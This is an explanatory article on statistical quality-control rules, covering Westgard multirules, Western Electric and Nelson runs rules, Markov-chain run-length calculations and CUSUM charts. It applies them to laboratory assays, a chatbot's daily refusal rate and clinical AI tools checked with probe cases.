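The two-sigma warning does affect 4_1s and 10_x, because their conditions can be met without any result passing two sigma. Sten Westgard (2023), in *What the Warning Rule Misses*, discusses a chart with four successive results beyond one sigma and no warning. Under the classic procedure, nobody would have investigated them. After a one-sigma shift, four successive results above the one-sigma line have about a 22% chance of all staying below two sigma. The warning step does remove about half of the false rejections from 4_1s,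 but these are rare anyway.

The step saved work in 1981, when staff plotted results by hand and would otherwise have had to check five rejection rules for every point. Two-sigma limits were also so familiar that turning them into a warning was easier than abolishing them. Software can now check every rule on every point, and the current recommendation is to drop 1_2s. Westgard QC, the Westgards' training company, adds that frequent two-sigma warnings led laboratory staff to ignore all flags, including real ones.

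Another way to use a warning is to take a fresh measurement. Westgard and Westgard (2011), in *Re-emerging Issues in QC Today*, discuss a proposal to repeat the controls once after a 1_2s warning and reject the run only if 2_2s then holds. They accept that this is an improvement if staff follow it strictly, but they fear that one repeat will turn into several, which would make faults harder to detect. With one control and a three-sigma shift, each result has an 84% chance of falling beyond two sigma, so the laboratory detects the fault with probability 0.84² = 71% if it repeats once. Detection drops to 50% if staff allow up to three repeats and accept the run as soon as one falls inside the limits, and to zero if they keep repeating until one does.

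Confirming a warning with a fresh sample is efficient. Suppose the company treats a refusal rate more than two sigma from the mean as a warning, then draws another 2,400 requests from the same day and raises an alarm only if the second rate is beyond two sigma on the same side. If the two samples are independent, the false-alarm probability is 0.1%, compared with 0.27% for the ordinary three-sigma rule. The chance of detecting a three-sigma rise on the first day increases from 50% to 71%. The company needs the second sample on fewer than 5% of days while the process is in control. However, a second sample only reduces false alarms caused by sampling error. If a news story has changed the day's requests, both samples will show the change, and the confirmation will be misleading.

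Some systems rely on people to confirm flags. *BeadWatch* describes software that monitors tests in tissue-typing laboratories and flags any control result beyond two sigma. The software tracks several measures on several instruments but doesn't correct for the number of checks, because a correction would make it less sensitive to real problems. The justification is that each flag leads to human review instead of automatic rejection. With ten independent checks, though, a reviewer would see at least one false flag about 38% of the time and may start to ignore flags.

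### How well the rule set performs

Westgard recommends choosing rules that have at least a 90% chance of detecting a medically important error and at most a 5% chance of a false rejection, preferably 1%. He defines a medically important error as a shift large enough to put 5% of results outside the allowable total error. In standard deviations, this shift is (allowable error − bias)/s − 1.65, where s is the method's standard deviation. For a cholesterol test with an allowable error of 10%, a bias of 1% and a standard deviation of 2%, it is (10 − 1)/2 − 1.65 = 2.85. With four controls, the set 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s/4_1s and a single limit at 2.5 standard deviations both meet the two targets. Westgard prefers single rules where they are good enough.

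Smaller errors are much harder to detect. In *The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) rule*, Linnet simulated the same four-rule set with four controls. The set had a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and detected a one-sigma shift only 20% of the time. Linnet set the false-alarm rates of competing methods to common values before comparing them, which many comparisons of rules do not do.

In *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control*, Walker, Pearson and Schmidt (2020) simulated a million measurements of one control at each size of shift. They added the rules one at a time, without a warning step. The table gives their rejection rates per measurement. The last row, calculated from the normal distribution, is for a single limit with the same false-rejection rate as the full set of rules.

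| Rules, joined by OR | In control | One-sigma shift | Two-sigma shift | Three-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1_3s | 0.27% | 2.3% | 15.8% | 50.0% |
| Add 2_2s | 0.36% | 3.8% | 24.0% | 58.6% |
| Add 4_1s | 0.46% | 6.0% | 28.9% | 59.3% |
| Add 10_x | 0.55% | 7.7% | 29.1% | 59.3% |
| Add R_4s | 0.63% | 7.7% | 29.1% | 59.3% |
| One limit at 2.73 sigma | 0.63% | 4.2% | 23.2% | 60.6% |

The first rules added provide most of the benefit. R_4s adds false rejections and no detection, as expected, since it is meant to detect scatter and the simulation contained only shifts. Walker and colleagues also question 10_x, although it helps a little with one-sigma shifts. The full set has more than twice the false rejections of 1_3s alone. When a single limit is set to allow as many false rejections as the full set, more than half of the full set's apparent gain for two-sigma shifts disappears, and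 the single limit is slightly better for three-sigma shifts.

Schmidt, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Precision quality control*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating an analyser that drifts, gets repaired and drifts again. They plotted false alarms against undetected errors for many single limits and five multi-rule sets. The multi-rule sets did slightly better than single limits when errors of two standard deviations were unacceptable, but no better when the test could tolerate errors of four standard deviations.

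Walker and colleagues describe another problem with the usual definition of a false alarm, which counts only alarms that occur when there is no shift at all. If a one-sigma shift is too small to matter, a laboratory using all five rules will reject 7.7% of measurements for a shift it has no reason to fix. An AI team would face the same problem with a very sensitive monitor, which may detect real but unimportant changes.

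Applying rules across controls has mixed effects too. For example, 2_2s might hold because a low- and a high-concentration control were both above two sigma. In simulations, Schmidt, Moore and Pearson (2020), in *The costs and benefits of cross-level quality control rules*, found that such rules detected more small shifts but also gave more false alarms. The effect was larger when shifts at the two concentrations were highly correlated. They could not easily identify circumstances in which the better detection outweighed the extra false alarms.

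### Changing the rules on five assays

Simulations assume that the process is in control until the simulated fault begins. Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software*, tried new rule sets in a working Italian laboratory on five blood-protein tests that had performed relatively poorly. The laboratory had been using 1_3s, 2_2s and R_4s. In June 2022 it switched to rules recommended by commercial software, which added 4_1s and 10_x for four of the tests. The software revised its recommendations twice over the next two months.

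The results hardly changed. The average scatter of the control results was 4.2% of the mean both before and after. The average bias relative to other laboratories went from +1.3% to −1.5%. Cristelli and colleagues concluded that the new rules had not improved monitoring.

This is weak evidence about the rules. Scatter and bias depend on the analyser, the reagents and what staff do after an alarm, and a better monitor may not change any of these within two months. The published results don't include how many real faults each rule set detected or how many false alarms it raised. The laboratory also changed reagent lots during the study, which could account for some of the differences.

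Staff had trouble following the rules about 8, 10 or 12 results on one side of the mean because such runs were fairly common, and at least one rejection rule was triggered every day. Five tests with two controls each give ten results a day, so at Walker and colleagues' rate of 0.63%, chance would cause a rejection about once in 16 days. Daily rejections suggest that the controls were not varying around the means on the charts, perhaps because of the new reagents. When the baseline no longer fits, adding sensitive rules mostly produces more alarms about that mismatch.

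The recommendations were also unstable. For one test, the software suggested two rules in June, four in July and one in August. It could make a recommendation from as few as 20 of the laboratory's own results, a small sample for estimating a standard deviation.

Other laboratories now choose a rule set for each test according to how many standard deviations fit within the allowable error. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for eight proteins in six Chinese laboratories in *The Application of Six Sigma to Assess the Analytical Performance*. For the antibody IgA, one laboratory's method was precise enough to need only the 1_3s rule, with two controls for every 1,000 patient samples. Another laboratory, with the same make of analyser, needed five rules and four controls for every 45 samples. Company dashboards that apply one rule set to every chart do not adjust for such differences.

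### Control samples for clinical AI

Raymond (2026), a pathologist, argues in *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?* that hospitals should govern clinical AI as they govern laboratory analysers, by validating each tool before use, monitoring it on a schedule, setting thresholds that trigger a review, and deciding in advance who is responsible when it fails. Raymond says most health systems have nothing like this for their AI tools. The article is an opinion piece with no trial, and Raymond does not specify what would serve as the control sample.

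Probe prompts are the obvious choice for the 1_3s and 2_2s rules. Every morning, a hospital could give a diagnostic model 50 fixed cases with known answers, chart the number it gets right, and apply both rules. This would detect some faults before the first patient of the day.

The hospital would have to estimate sigma from repeated runs, as laboratories do. Suppose the model always gets 40 of the 50 cases right and gets each of the other 10 right half the time. The average score is 45, and the standard deviation is √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.6 cases. The usual formula for a proportion gives √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 2.1 cases, which would make the limits a third too wide. If the model's answers never vary, sigma is zero and the Westgard rules have no purpose.

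Coverage is a more serious difficulty. A cholesterol test measures one quantity, so if controls show that it is accurate at a low and a high concentration, it is probably accurate in between. Medical questions don't lie on a scale like this, so two or three well-chosen questions can't check a model's accuracy in the same way.

Even laboratory control samples can be unrepresentative, because manufacturers add stabilisers and other substances that may make them behave differently from patients' samples (Ricós, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues, 2022, *Internal quality control*). Tidy test cases could differ from real medical records in a similar way, and if they are public, a vendor may have trained its model on them. Laboratories partly address the problem by also charting the average of patients' results. This is similar to charting live traffic and has the same weakness, since the average moves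 when the patients change.

Raymond also notes that the errors differ in form. An analyser returns a number, which a doctor can question, have measured again or compare with the patient's condition. An AI system can return a wrong answer that is fluent and confident, and therefore harder to challenge. Controls are also harder to score when the answers are written, because a hospital needs a clinician or a judge model to grade them, whereas a laboratory can subtract the known value from the measured one.

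Laboratories usually know when something has changed. In *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reset the mean on their charts whenever a new lot of reagent arrived, using the first 15 control results from that lot. A hospital could reset its baseline the same way after a model update if the vendor announces it. Otherwise, the hospital can't tell whether to reset the baseline or investigate a fault. Resetting is also risky because, if the new version is worse from the start, its worse results become the baseline.

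Finally, a laboratory can hold back a run's results until the controls pass, and if they fail, it can recalibrate the analyser and measure the samples again. But clinicians may act on an AI system's advice within seconds. If the next morning's probes fail, the hospital can suspend the tool or return to an earlier version, provided the vendor still offers one, but it can't usually repair the model. Someone also has to work out which of the previous day's patients may have been affected.

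## Rules that combine successive samples

Suppose the chatbot's refusal rate on four successive days is 4.5%, 4.6%, 4.5% and 4.7%. The upper limit is 5.2%, so the three-sigma rule raises no alarm. But all four rates are more than one sigma (0.4 percentage points) above the average of 4.0%. If nothing has changed, the chance that any given four days are all that high is only about 1 in 1,600. A runs rule detects patterns like this one by applying an AND or k-of-n condition to successive points on a single chart, instead of to several checks on the same evening.

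### The Western Electric and Nelson rules

The best-known set of these rules comes from a 1956 handbook by Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturing company, which wanted line workers and engineers to read control charts the same way. In 1984 the statistician Lloyd Nelson published a longer list. He raised the number of successive points required on one side of the centre line from eight to nine and added four patterns.

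| Pattern | Western Electric | Nelson | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point beyond three sigma | Yes | Yes | A large change |
| Two of three successive points beyond two sigma, same side | Yes | Yes | A medium shift |
| Four of five successive points beyond one sigma, same side | Yes | Yes | A small shift |
| Successive points on the same side of the centre line | Eight | Nine | A small, lasting shift |
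| Six points in a row, each higher (or each lower) than the last | No | Yes | A trend |
| Fourteen points in a row that alternate up and down | No | Yes | Two sources taking turns |
| Fifteen points in a row within one sigma of the centre | No | Yes | Limits that are too wide |
| Eight points in a row beyond one sigma, with some on each side | No | Yes | A mixture of two sources |

Not all of these patterns indicate a shift. Fifteen points close to the centre line suggest that the estimate of sigma is too high. The hospital that tests its diagnostic model on the same 50 cases every morning could make this mistake by using the usual formula for a proportion, which gives a sigma of 2.1 cases instead of 1.6. The results from any given 15 mornings would then have an 18% chance of all falling within one estimated sigma of the centre line, compared with 0.3% with the correct sigma.

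Each rule about several successive points is an AND rule or a k-of-n rule applied across time. "Eight points in a row on one side of the center line" is an AND rule because all eight points must meet the condition, while "two of three points beyond two sigma" is a k-of-n rule. The rules are then combined with OR, so any one pattern is enough to raise an alarm.

A k-of-n rule has to require *at least* k points beyond the limit, but it is easy to write code that requires exactly k. In *On the Performance of Different Control Charting Rules*, Riaz, Mehmood and Does (2011) calculated the effect of requiring exactly two of three points above a limit on a chart of a process's variance. Three successive points met the condition 44% of the time when the variance doubled, 12% when it quadrupled and 0.4% when it rose tenfold, because after a very large change all three points are above the limit. In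 live use the mistake does less harm if the fault starts suddenly, because the second day of the fault usually brings the count to exactly two. If the fault was already there when monitoring began, the rule might never raise an alarm.

### Why the false-alarm probabilities don't add up

Adding up the chance of each pattern occurring overstates the false-alarm rate of a set of rules, for two reasons.

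A rule that signals when eight successive points fall on the same side of the centre line uses overlapping windows, which lengthens the average wait for the first false alarm. When the process is in control, eight given points all fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)^8, or 1 in 128. If every day brought eight new points, a false alarm would come every 128 days on average. But each day's window shares seven of its eight points with the previous day's. Once a run reaches eight, it has a 50% chance of reaching nine, in which case the rule signals again the next day. False alarms therefore come in clusters that average two days, and new clusters start half as often as the 128-day figure suggests. The average wait for the first false alarm is 255 days.

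Overlapping windows can also make a rule look more sensitive than it is. Riaz and colleagues tried two rules on 51 averages of electrical resistance measurements from Shewhart's 1931 book. The first rule signals whenever a point falls outside the ordinary limits, and it gave ten signals. The second signals when at least one of two successive points falls outside slightly wider limits, and it gave 13. They present the higher count as an advantage, but an extreme point can trigger the second rule twice, once when it arrives and again when the next point does. The positions of the 13 signals show that they came from no more than eight separate points, and the wider limits missed two groups that the ordinary limits caught.

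The second reason is that different rules use the same points. If one day is 2.5 sigma above the centre and the next is 3.2 sigma above, the second day satisfies both the three-sigma rule and the two-of-three rule, but the team receives only one alarm. *Signal Probabilities of Runs Rules Supplementing a Shewhart Control Chart* (Champ and Woodall, 1997) gives a method for calculating the probability that each rule, or each combination of rules, causes the alarm.

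### Calculating run lengths with a Markov chain

The exact method comes from an earlier paper by Champ and Woodall, *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987), which treats the chart as a Markov chain. A Markov chain is a process that moves among a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Here, each state records just enough about recent points to determine which future points would complete a pattern.

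The smallest useful case is a rule that raises an alarm when two successive points are above an upper limit. Let p be the probability that a point is above it, and assume that the points are independent. The chain needs three states:

- In state 0, the latest point is not above the limit.
- In state 1, the latest point is above the limit but the one before it was not.
- In the alarm state, the last two points are both above the limit.

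From state 0, the next point moves the chain to state 1 with probability p and otherwise leaves it in state 0. From state 1, the next point causes an alarm with probability p and otherwise returns the chain to state 0. Let E₀ and E₁ be the average numbers of further points until an alarm from states 0 and 1. Each step uses up one point, so

E₀ = 1 + (1 − p)E₀ + pE₁

E₁ = 1 + (1 − p)E₀

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p²E₀ = 1 + p. A new chart starts in state 0, so

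ARL = (1 + p)/p²

An in-control point exceeds a limit of 1.78 sigma with probability 0.0374, and the formula gives an ARL of 741 points. Adding a matching lower limit halves this to 370, the same as for a three-sigma chart. The two alarm rates add exactly here because a run above the upper limit and a run below the lower one can't share points.

After an upward shift of one sigma, the upper limit is 0.78 sigma above the new mean and p rises to 0.217. The ARL is 1.217/0.217², or about 26 points, compared with 44 for the three-sigma rule. After a three-sigma shift, p is 0.889 and the ARL is 2.4, compared with 2.0 for the three-sigma rule. Klein's *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart* (2000) gives the same figures and finds that the two-in-a-row rule is faster than the three-sigma rule for shifts up to about 2.6 sigma.

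For the chatbot, the new limits are 3.3% and 4.7%. If the refusal rate rises to 4.4%, the company can expect an alarm 18 days sooner than with the three-sigma rule. At a million requests a day, that prevents about 72,000 needless refusals, with no increase in false alarms.

Larger sets of rules work the same way but need many more states. *ARL With Supplementary Run Rules*, a sample program from the statistics software company SAS, defines each rule as at least k of the last m points falling in some interval. For each rule, the program records which of the last m − 1 points fell in the interval. The Western Electric set has eight such rules, counting the upper and lower sides separately, and needs 26 yes-or-no entries, which in principle allow about 67 million states. The program generates only the states that the chart can reach and merges those that lead to the same future behavior. It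 then calculates the whole distribution of waiting times as well as the average.

### How the full Western Electric set performs

The table gives the in-control figures for each Western Electric rule on its own, calculated from the normal distribution.

| Rule | Chance that a given window fits | In-control ARL |
|---|---|---|
| One beyond three sigma | 0.27% | 370 |
| Two of three beyond two sigma | 0.31% | 511 |
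| Four of five beyond one sigma | 0.55% | 291 |
| Eight on one side | 0.78% | 255 |

The chances in the middle column add up to 1.9%, which would mean a false alarm every 52 points. The run lengths account for overlapping windows, and their reciprocals (1/370, 1/511, 1/291 and 1/255) add up to 0.012, or one false alarm every 83 points. The exact calculation also accounts for points that the rules share and gives one every 91.75 points. *Shewhart control chart rules*, a guide from the software maker Analyse-it, includes this figure, and Klein rounds it to 92.

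*New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (Antzoulakos and Rakitzis, 2010) gives slightly different numbers, 94.75 in the text and 94.57 in a table, and credits both to a 1990 paper by A. C. Palm. The difference has no practical importance, because on any of these figures the full set gives about four times as many false alarms as the three-sigma rule alone. A daily chart would have one false alarm every three months, and the team with 100 daily charts would have about one every day.

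In return, the set detects a one-sigma shift in about 9 points instead of 44. Some of this improvement comes from allowing more false alarms. To separate that from the effect of combining rules, the next table includes a single limit at 2.55 sigma, which has almost the same in-control ARL as the full set.

| Rule | In control | One-sigma shift | Two-sigma shift | Three-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
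| One limit at 3 sigma | 370 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| One limit at 2.55 sigma | 92 | 16 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Full Western Electric set | 92–95 | 9.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Moving the single limit inwards reduces the wait for a one-sigma shift from 44 points to 16, and using runs rules, which consider the pattern of successive points, reduces it further to 9. For a two-sigma shift, the runs rules improve very little on the tighter limit, and for a three-sigma shift they are slightly worse. The main reason to use them is to find small, lasting shifts.

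### Rules with retuned limits

Western Electric's limits at one, two and three sigma are easy to draw, but nobody chose them to give a particular false-alarm rate. Several statisticians have instead proposed using a single runs rule with its limit set to give an in-control average run length of 370, which allows a fair comparison with the three-sigma rule.

Klein built on a proposal by Cyrus Derman and Sheldon Ross, whose rule counted two successive points outside the limits even if one was high and the other low. Such opposite pairs are common by chance but rare after a shift, so counting them requires wider limits, at 1.93 sigma, and a one-sigma shift takes 37 points to detect. Klein required both points to be on the same side, which allows limits at 1.78 sigma and detects the same shift in 26 points.

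Michael Khoo extended the comparison to longer windows in a 2004 simulation study and found that the three-of-four rule was the most sensitive of his rules to small shifts. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis then added a restriction. In a three-of-five rule, for example, up to two points may fall short of the limit, but they must be on the same side of the centre line as the other three. Real shifts usually meet this condition and chance patterns often don't, so the limit can be set closer to the centre line. The table gives their results for charts with an in-control ARL of 370.

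| Rule | Limit, in sigmas | 0.6-sigma shift | One-sigma shift | Two-sigma shift | Three-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 3.00 | 120 | 43.9 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Two in a row | 1.78 | 79 | 25.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Two of three | 1.93 | 73 | 23.3 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Three of four | 1.39 | 57 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Three of five, restricted | 1.36 | 48 | 15.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

On average, the restricted three-of-five rule detects a one-sigma shift nearly three times as fast as the three-sigma rule. It detects half of these shifts within 11 points, but one in 20 takes more than 41.

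Antzoulakos and Rakitzis also tightened this rule's limit to 1.05 sigma, which gives about as many false alarms as the full set of four Western Electric rules. It then detects a one-sigma shift in 9.3 points, almost the same as the full set. It is slower to detect a three-sigma shift (3.1 points instead of 1.7) because it needs three unusual points to signal. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, a review of current practice, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) note that many people still use the Western Electric rules, although those of Antzoulakos and Rakitzis are more efficient.

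A simpler rule can also be easier to use. Klein describes a factory where staff found the three-sigma rule and three runs rules hard to operate together, so Arnon Hurwitz and Manu Mathur replaced them with a single rule that signals when two points in a row fall beyond 1.5 sigma. They intended the new rule to have roughly the same false-alarm rate as the old set. By the formula above, it has an in-control ARL of about 120 and detects a one-sigma shift in 14 points, so it gave fewer false alarms but detected shifts more slowly. Klein notes that nobody reported the false alarms from either version as a nuisance.

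Most published run lengths assume that the shift is present from the first point on the chart. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that some methods look good on this measure but are poor at detecting a change that comes later, as most real changes do. The two-in-a-row rule detects a shift slightly sooner if it begins after a long period in control. The average wait falls from 25.8 points to about 25.6, because the last point before the shift may already be above the limit by chance. *Steady-State Run Length Analysis of a Shewhart Quality Control Chart* (Champ, 1992) extends the Markov-chain method to calculate run lengths for such delayed changes under any set of runs rules.

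Runs rules can improve a chart that otherwise uses only the latest point. Klein concedes that charts that accumulate evidence directly, such as the EWMA, detect small shifts even faster. Adding runs rules to those charts doesn't seem to help. In simulations for *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021), an ordinary CUSUM chart beat every version with runs rules when all had the same false-alarm rate.

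### Trend rules

Gradual drift is a particular worry with deployed models, and Nelson's rule about six points in a row rising or falling seems well suited to detecting it. SAS's *Interpreting Standard Tests for Special Causes* lists the kinds of causes Nelson had in mind, such as tool wear, weakening chemical baths and workers becoming more skilled. Nelson recommended routinely using this rule with three others: the three-sigma rule, nine points in a row on one side of the center line, and fourteen points in a row alternating up and down. He put the combined chance of a false signal at less than one in a hundred.

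The trend rule detects very little. In *Run Charts Revisited*, Anhøj and Olesen (2014) simulated charts on which the mean rose by 0.3 standard deviations at every point, and applied a version of the rule in which the required trend length depends on the length of the chart. Only about 20% of charts with 100 points showed a significant trend, although the mean had moved by about 30 standard deviations by then. Two other rules, based on where points lie relative to the centre line, had detected the drift on nearly all charts by the 20th point. Anhøj and Olesen call the trend rule "virtually useless" for its intended purpose and recommend dropping it.

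The rule fails because it compares each point only with the one before. When the mean drifts upward by 0.3 sigma per day, the chance that tomorrow's value is higher than today's is 58%, compared with 50% when nothing is changing. A long unbroken rise therefore remains unlikely, however far the mean has moved. The ordinary three-sigma rule compares each point with the baseline and would detect this drift after about eight days on average.

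Nelson's version also produces false alarms. If nothing is changing, six successive points are equally likely to fall in any of 720 orders, and two of these trigger the rule, one steadily rising and one steadily falling. Allowing for overlapping windows, the rule gives a false alarm about every 420 points. Adding it to a three-sigma chart therefore nearly doubles the chart's false alarms.

### Which rules to keep

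Jacob Anhøj, a Danish physician who works on quality improvement in hospitals, has spent several years testing which rules are worth using. He and his colleagues recommend two rules that need only a centre line, usually the median of the data. The first signals a change when an unusually long run of points falls on one side of the line, and the second when there are unusually few crossings, where successive points fall on opposite sides.

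The limits for both rules depend on the number of points, n. A run is unusually long if it exceeds log₂(n) + 3, rounded to the nearest whole number. When the process is in control, each successive pair of points is as likely to cross the centre line as not, so the number of crossings follows a binomial distribution with n − 1 trials and a probability of one half. The number of crossings is unusually low if it falls below the 5th percentile of that distribution. On a chart with 20 points, a run of eight or more is a signal, as is a total of five or fewer crossings. Each rule gives false signals on about 5% of charts, whatever their length. In Anhøj and Olesen's simulations, the run rule detected a shift of one standard deviation on about 70% of 20-point charts, and the crossings rule detected it on about 60%.

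Since the two rules use the same points, their combined error rate has to be calculated or simulated jointly. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2020), in *Smooth operator*, released software that calculates this rate exactly and used the results to suggest small adjustments to the limits. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* reports a simulation of 24-point charts, half of which had a shift of two standard deviations in the last 12 points. The pair of rules gave a signal on 88.5% of the charts with a shift and 7.3% of those without, a ratio of about 12.

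In *Sense and sensibility*, Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018) compared these rules with the Western Electric set on 60,000 simulated series, half of them with a two-sigma shift. Both sets did well with 10 points. With 20 or 40 points, Anhøj's rules did slightly better, either alone or together with the three-sigma rule. One reason is that the Western Electric rules don't adjust for the length of the chart, so false alarms accumulate. An in-control chart of 40 points has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. The comparison covered only one size of shift, which was present throughout each shifted series.

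They advise beginning with the run and crossings rules and adding the three-sigma rule once the process has settled at an acceptable level. They still consider the full Western Electric set useful for a well-behaved process with a known centre and sigma, where it can detect a shift sooner.

This advice suits the review of a finished chart better than a daily alarm. If the company applied the two rules every evening to the chatbot's most recent 24 days, a false signal would be present on about 7% of evenings even if nothing had changed, often the same signal for several days in a row. Letting the chart grow instead would make recent changes harder to see, because at 100 points a run has to reach 11 days before it counts. The company could reasonably use the two rules once on the baseline data, to check that the refusal rate was steady before calculating limits, and use rules with a known ARL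 for the daily alarm.

### Faults shorter than the window

An AND rule across time can miss a fault that doesn't last long enough to satisfy it. A rule that requires two samples in a row beyond 1.78 sigma detects lasting shifts well. But suppose the refusal rate jumps for one day and then recovers. The rule can raise an alarm only if the day before or the day after also happens to be above the limit, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.0374)², or 7%. Even if the chatbot refused every request on the day of the jump, the rule would still miss the fault 93% of the time.

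The blind spot gets longer as the window does. The table gives the chance of an alarm for a fault large enough to push every affected point beyond any limit.

| Rule | Fault lasts one day | Two days | Three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beyond 3 sigma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two in a row beyond 1.78 sigma | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Three of four beyond 1.39 sigma | 5% | 29% | 100% |
| Eight in a row on one side | 4% | 6% | 11% |

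Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that most research measures how quickly a chart detects lasting shifts, and that anyone interested in temporary shifts should check separately whether a method can detect them. The three-sigma rule is usually the better choice for temporary shifts.

The company can use both rules by joining them with OR and widening both limits slightly to keep the false-alarm rate the same. The same Markov-chain calculation, with one extra way to reach the alarm state, gives an in-control ARL of 370 for limits of 3.2 sigma for a single point and 1.93 sigma for two in a row.

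| Rule, with an in-control ARL of 370 | Wait for a lasting one-sigma shift | Wait for a lasting three-sigma shift | Chance of detecting a one-day, three-sigma jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beyond 3 sigma | 44 days | 2.0 days | 50% |
| Two in a row beyond 1.78 sigma | 26 days | 2.4 days | 7% |
| One beyond 3.2 sigma OR two in a row beyond 1.93 sigma | 27 days | 1.8 days | 44% |

The combined rule detects the small shift nearly as fast as the two-in-a-row rule, and the large shift faster than either rule alone. It also detects most of the one-day jumps that the three-sigma rule would, and almost all very large one-day jumps.

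Sampling more often also helps detect short faults. The daily chart has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a botched update that triples the refusal rate for three hours. If the company spreads the same requests over hourly samples of 100, ten or more refusals in a sample put a point above the upper three-sigma limit. At least one of the three affected hours will reach ten refusals 99% of the time, but the hourly chart also gives a false alarm every six days on average.

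Requiring two such hours in a row makes false alarms much rarer. An ordinary hour has a 0.68% chance of ten or more refusals, so the formula gives an average of about 21,500 hours, or nearly two and a half years, between false alarms. During the three-hour fault, each hour has a 77% chance of reaching ten, so the chance that at least two successive hours do is 0.77² × (2 − 0.77), or about 73%. The company would detect twice as many of these faults as with the daily chart, with fewer false alarms and the same number of requests. A fault that lasted only one hour would still almost always go undetected.

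## Charts that accumulate evidence instead of adding rules

A runs rule records only whether each point is beyond a limit. Refusal rates of 4.41% and 4.79% count equally towards "four of five beyond one sigma", and a rate of 4.39% doesn't count at all. Two older alternatives use how far each point is from the centre line. E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart in 1954, and S. W. Roberts proposed the EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart in 1959.

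### Working a CUSUM by hand

To watch for increases, the company converts each day's refusal rate to z_t, its distance from the in-control average in sigmas. It subtracts a constant k, called the allowance, and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with −z_t in place of z_t, detects decreases. Zamzmi and colleagues give k = 0.5 and h = 4 as common settings.

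While the process is in control, z_t averages zero, so the allowance lowers the sum by half a sigma a day. After a one-sigma shift, the sum rises by half a sigma a day. The sum can't go below zero, so a month of low refusal rates doesn't leave a deficit that would delay detection of a new fault.

The table shows eight days of data for the chatbot, with a centre line of 4.0% and a sigma of 0.4 points. The last column is for the EWMA, explained below.

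| Day | Refusal rate | z | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | −0.25 | 0 | 3.98% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 4.13% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.75 | 2.25 | 4.27% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.75 | 2.50 | 4.28% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.26% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 1.75 | 3.75 | 4.37% |
| 7 | 4.1% | 0.25 | 3.50 | 4.30% |
| 8 | 4.8% | 2.00 | 5.00 | 4.43% |

On day 8 the sum passes 4 and the chart raises an alarm. No rate was near the three-sigma limit of 5.2%, and none of the Western Electric patterns occurred. At most three days in any five were beyond one sigma, and only seven days in a row were above the centre line, because day 1 was below it.

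The sum was last at zero on day 1, which suggests that the increase began on day 2. The average rate since then, 4.49%, is an estimate of the new level. Both estimates are rough. In a simulated example in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the sum had already been above zero for six points when the mean rose from 50 to about 56.5, so the same calculation put the new mean at 55.2.

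### Choosing the allowance

The usual advice is to set k to half the shift one wants to detect, so k = δ/2 for a shift of δ sigma. If the charted number follows a normal distribution, a value z is exp(δz − δ²/2) times as likely after the shift as before it. The logarithm of this ratio is δ(z − δ/2), so each day's addition to the sum is proportional to that day's evidence for the shift. For δ = 1 and h = 4, the alarm goes off when the results since the last reset are more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely under a one-sigma shift as under no change.

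With this choice, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection time of any chart with the same in-control ARL, as George Moustakides proved in 1986. The worst case is a change that comes when the chart would take longest to detect it. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides, slightly overstates this result by describing the detection time as the shortest without limiting the claim to the worst case. Other charts can be faster if the shift is there from the first point.

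### CUSUM against the Western Electric set

SAS lists an in-control ARL of 167.68 for a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4, and an ARL of 8.38 after a one-sigma shift. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund makes these figures easy to check. For one of the two sums,

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. In control, Δ is −0.5 and b is 5.166, which gives 338 points. Two sums produce twice as many false alarms, so the two-sided chart has an ARL of about 169. After a one-sigma shift, Δ is 0.5 and the formula gives 8.3.

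The full Western Electric set has an in-control ARL of about 92 and takes 9.2 points to detect the same shift, so it gives over 80% more false alarms than the CUSUM and still detects the shift more slowly. It is a little faster for larger shifts, but partly because it gives more false alarms. The last row of the table shows the CUSUM with h lowered until it gives as many false alarms as the Western Electric set.

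| Chart | In control | One-sigma shift | Two-sigma shift | Three-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Electric set | 92 | 9.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 3.42 | 92 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The rule set performs worse on small shifts because it discards most of the information in each point. In the eight-day example, days 4, 5 and 7 were above average but contributed nothing to the one-sigma and two-sigma rules. Each rule also has a fixed window. The three-point rule drops a high value after three days, while a CUSUM includes every value since its last reset. Every rule also adds some false alarms, even when another rule would have detected the same fault.

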